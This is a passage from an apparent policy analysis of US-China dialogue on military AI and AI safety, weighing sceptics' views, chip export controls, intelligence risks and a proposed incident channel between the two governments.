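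### What the sceptics say

Some analysts think Beijing wants talks mainly to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said after Shenzhen that China's goal had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group judged that China had gained strategic space while the United States had gained nothing. Washington can look just as insincere to Beijing, since Bessent defended America's lead in the same interview where he described the understanding on military AI.

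Talks provide cover for a race only if they make someone less vigilant. So far they have not had that effect on Washington, which tightened its chip rules days before the summit. The effect is more plausible among the public and legislators, who may see less need for a law after hearing that two presidents have agreed to keep humans in control. That understanding requires nothing of any company. Publishing what the two sides have and have not agreed would reduce this risk and partly answer outsiders who object to talks between only two countries.

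The talks will also give each side intelligence about the other. Each delegation will study the other's questions, because a question about a particular weakness suggests that the questioner has seen it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Even a small disclosure could be valuable in such a race. A narrow agenda reduces how much each side reveals but does not prevent all disclosure.

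China could use the dialogue as a bargaining chip over technology controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing needed to stop the spiral of new export restrictions and that Trump was "Xi's best option", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Cooperation on AI safety is one thing Xi can offer Trump, who likes to announce agreements. This gives Beijing a reason to attend for now, but the sceptics are right that attendance on these terms is fragile, because that reason would disappear if the offer brought no relief on chips.

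Companies also release new models far more often than diplomats meet. The scientists in London warned that, within a year, non-state groups with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. A dialogue that met every six months would hold two sessions in that time, too few to negotiate over each new model. Officials could still agree on procedures that don't need to change with each release, such as whom to call and what to put in an incident notice.

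McGuire concludes that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow. Events since then mostly support him, as the two leaders have added only one unwritten understanding.

He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who also expected no breakthrough in November, said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Some work also remains to be done within the limits McGuire describes. Trump and Xi have already approved an incident channel, so their officials could staff it, test it and agree on what to report without waiting for relations to improve.
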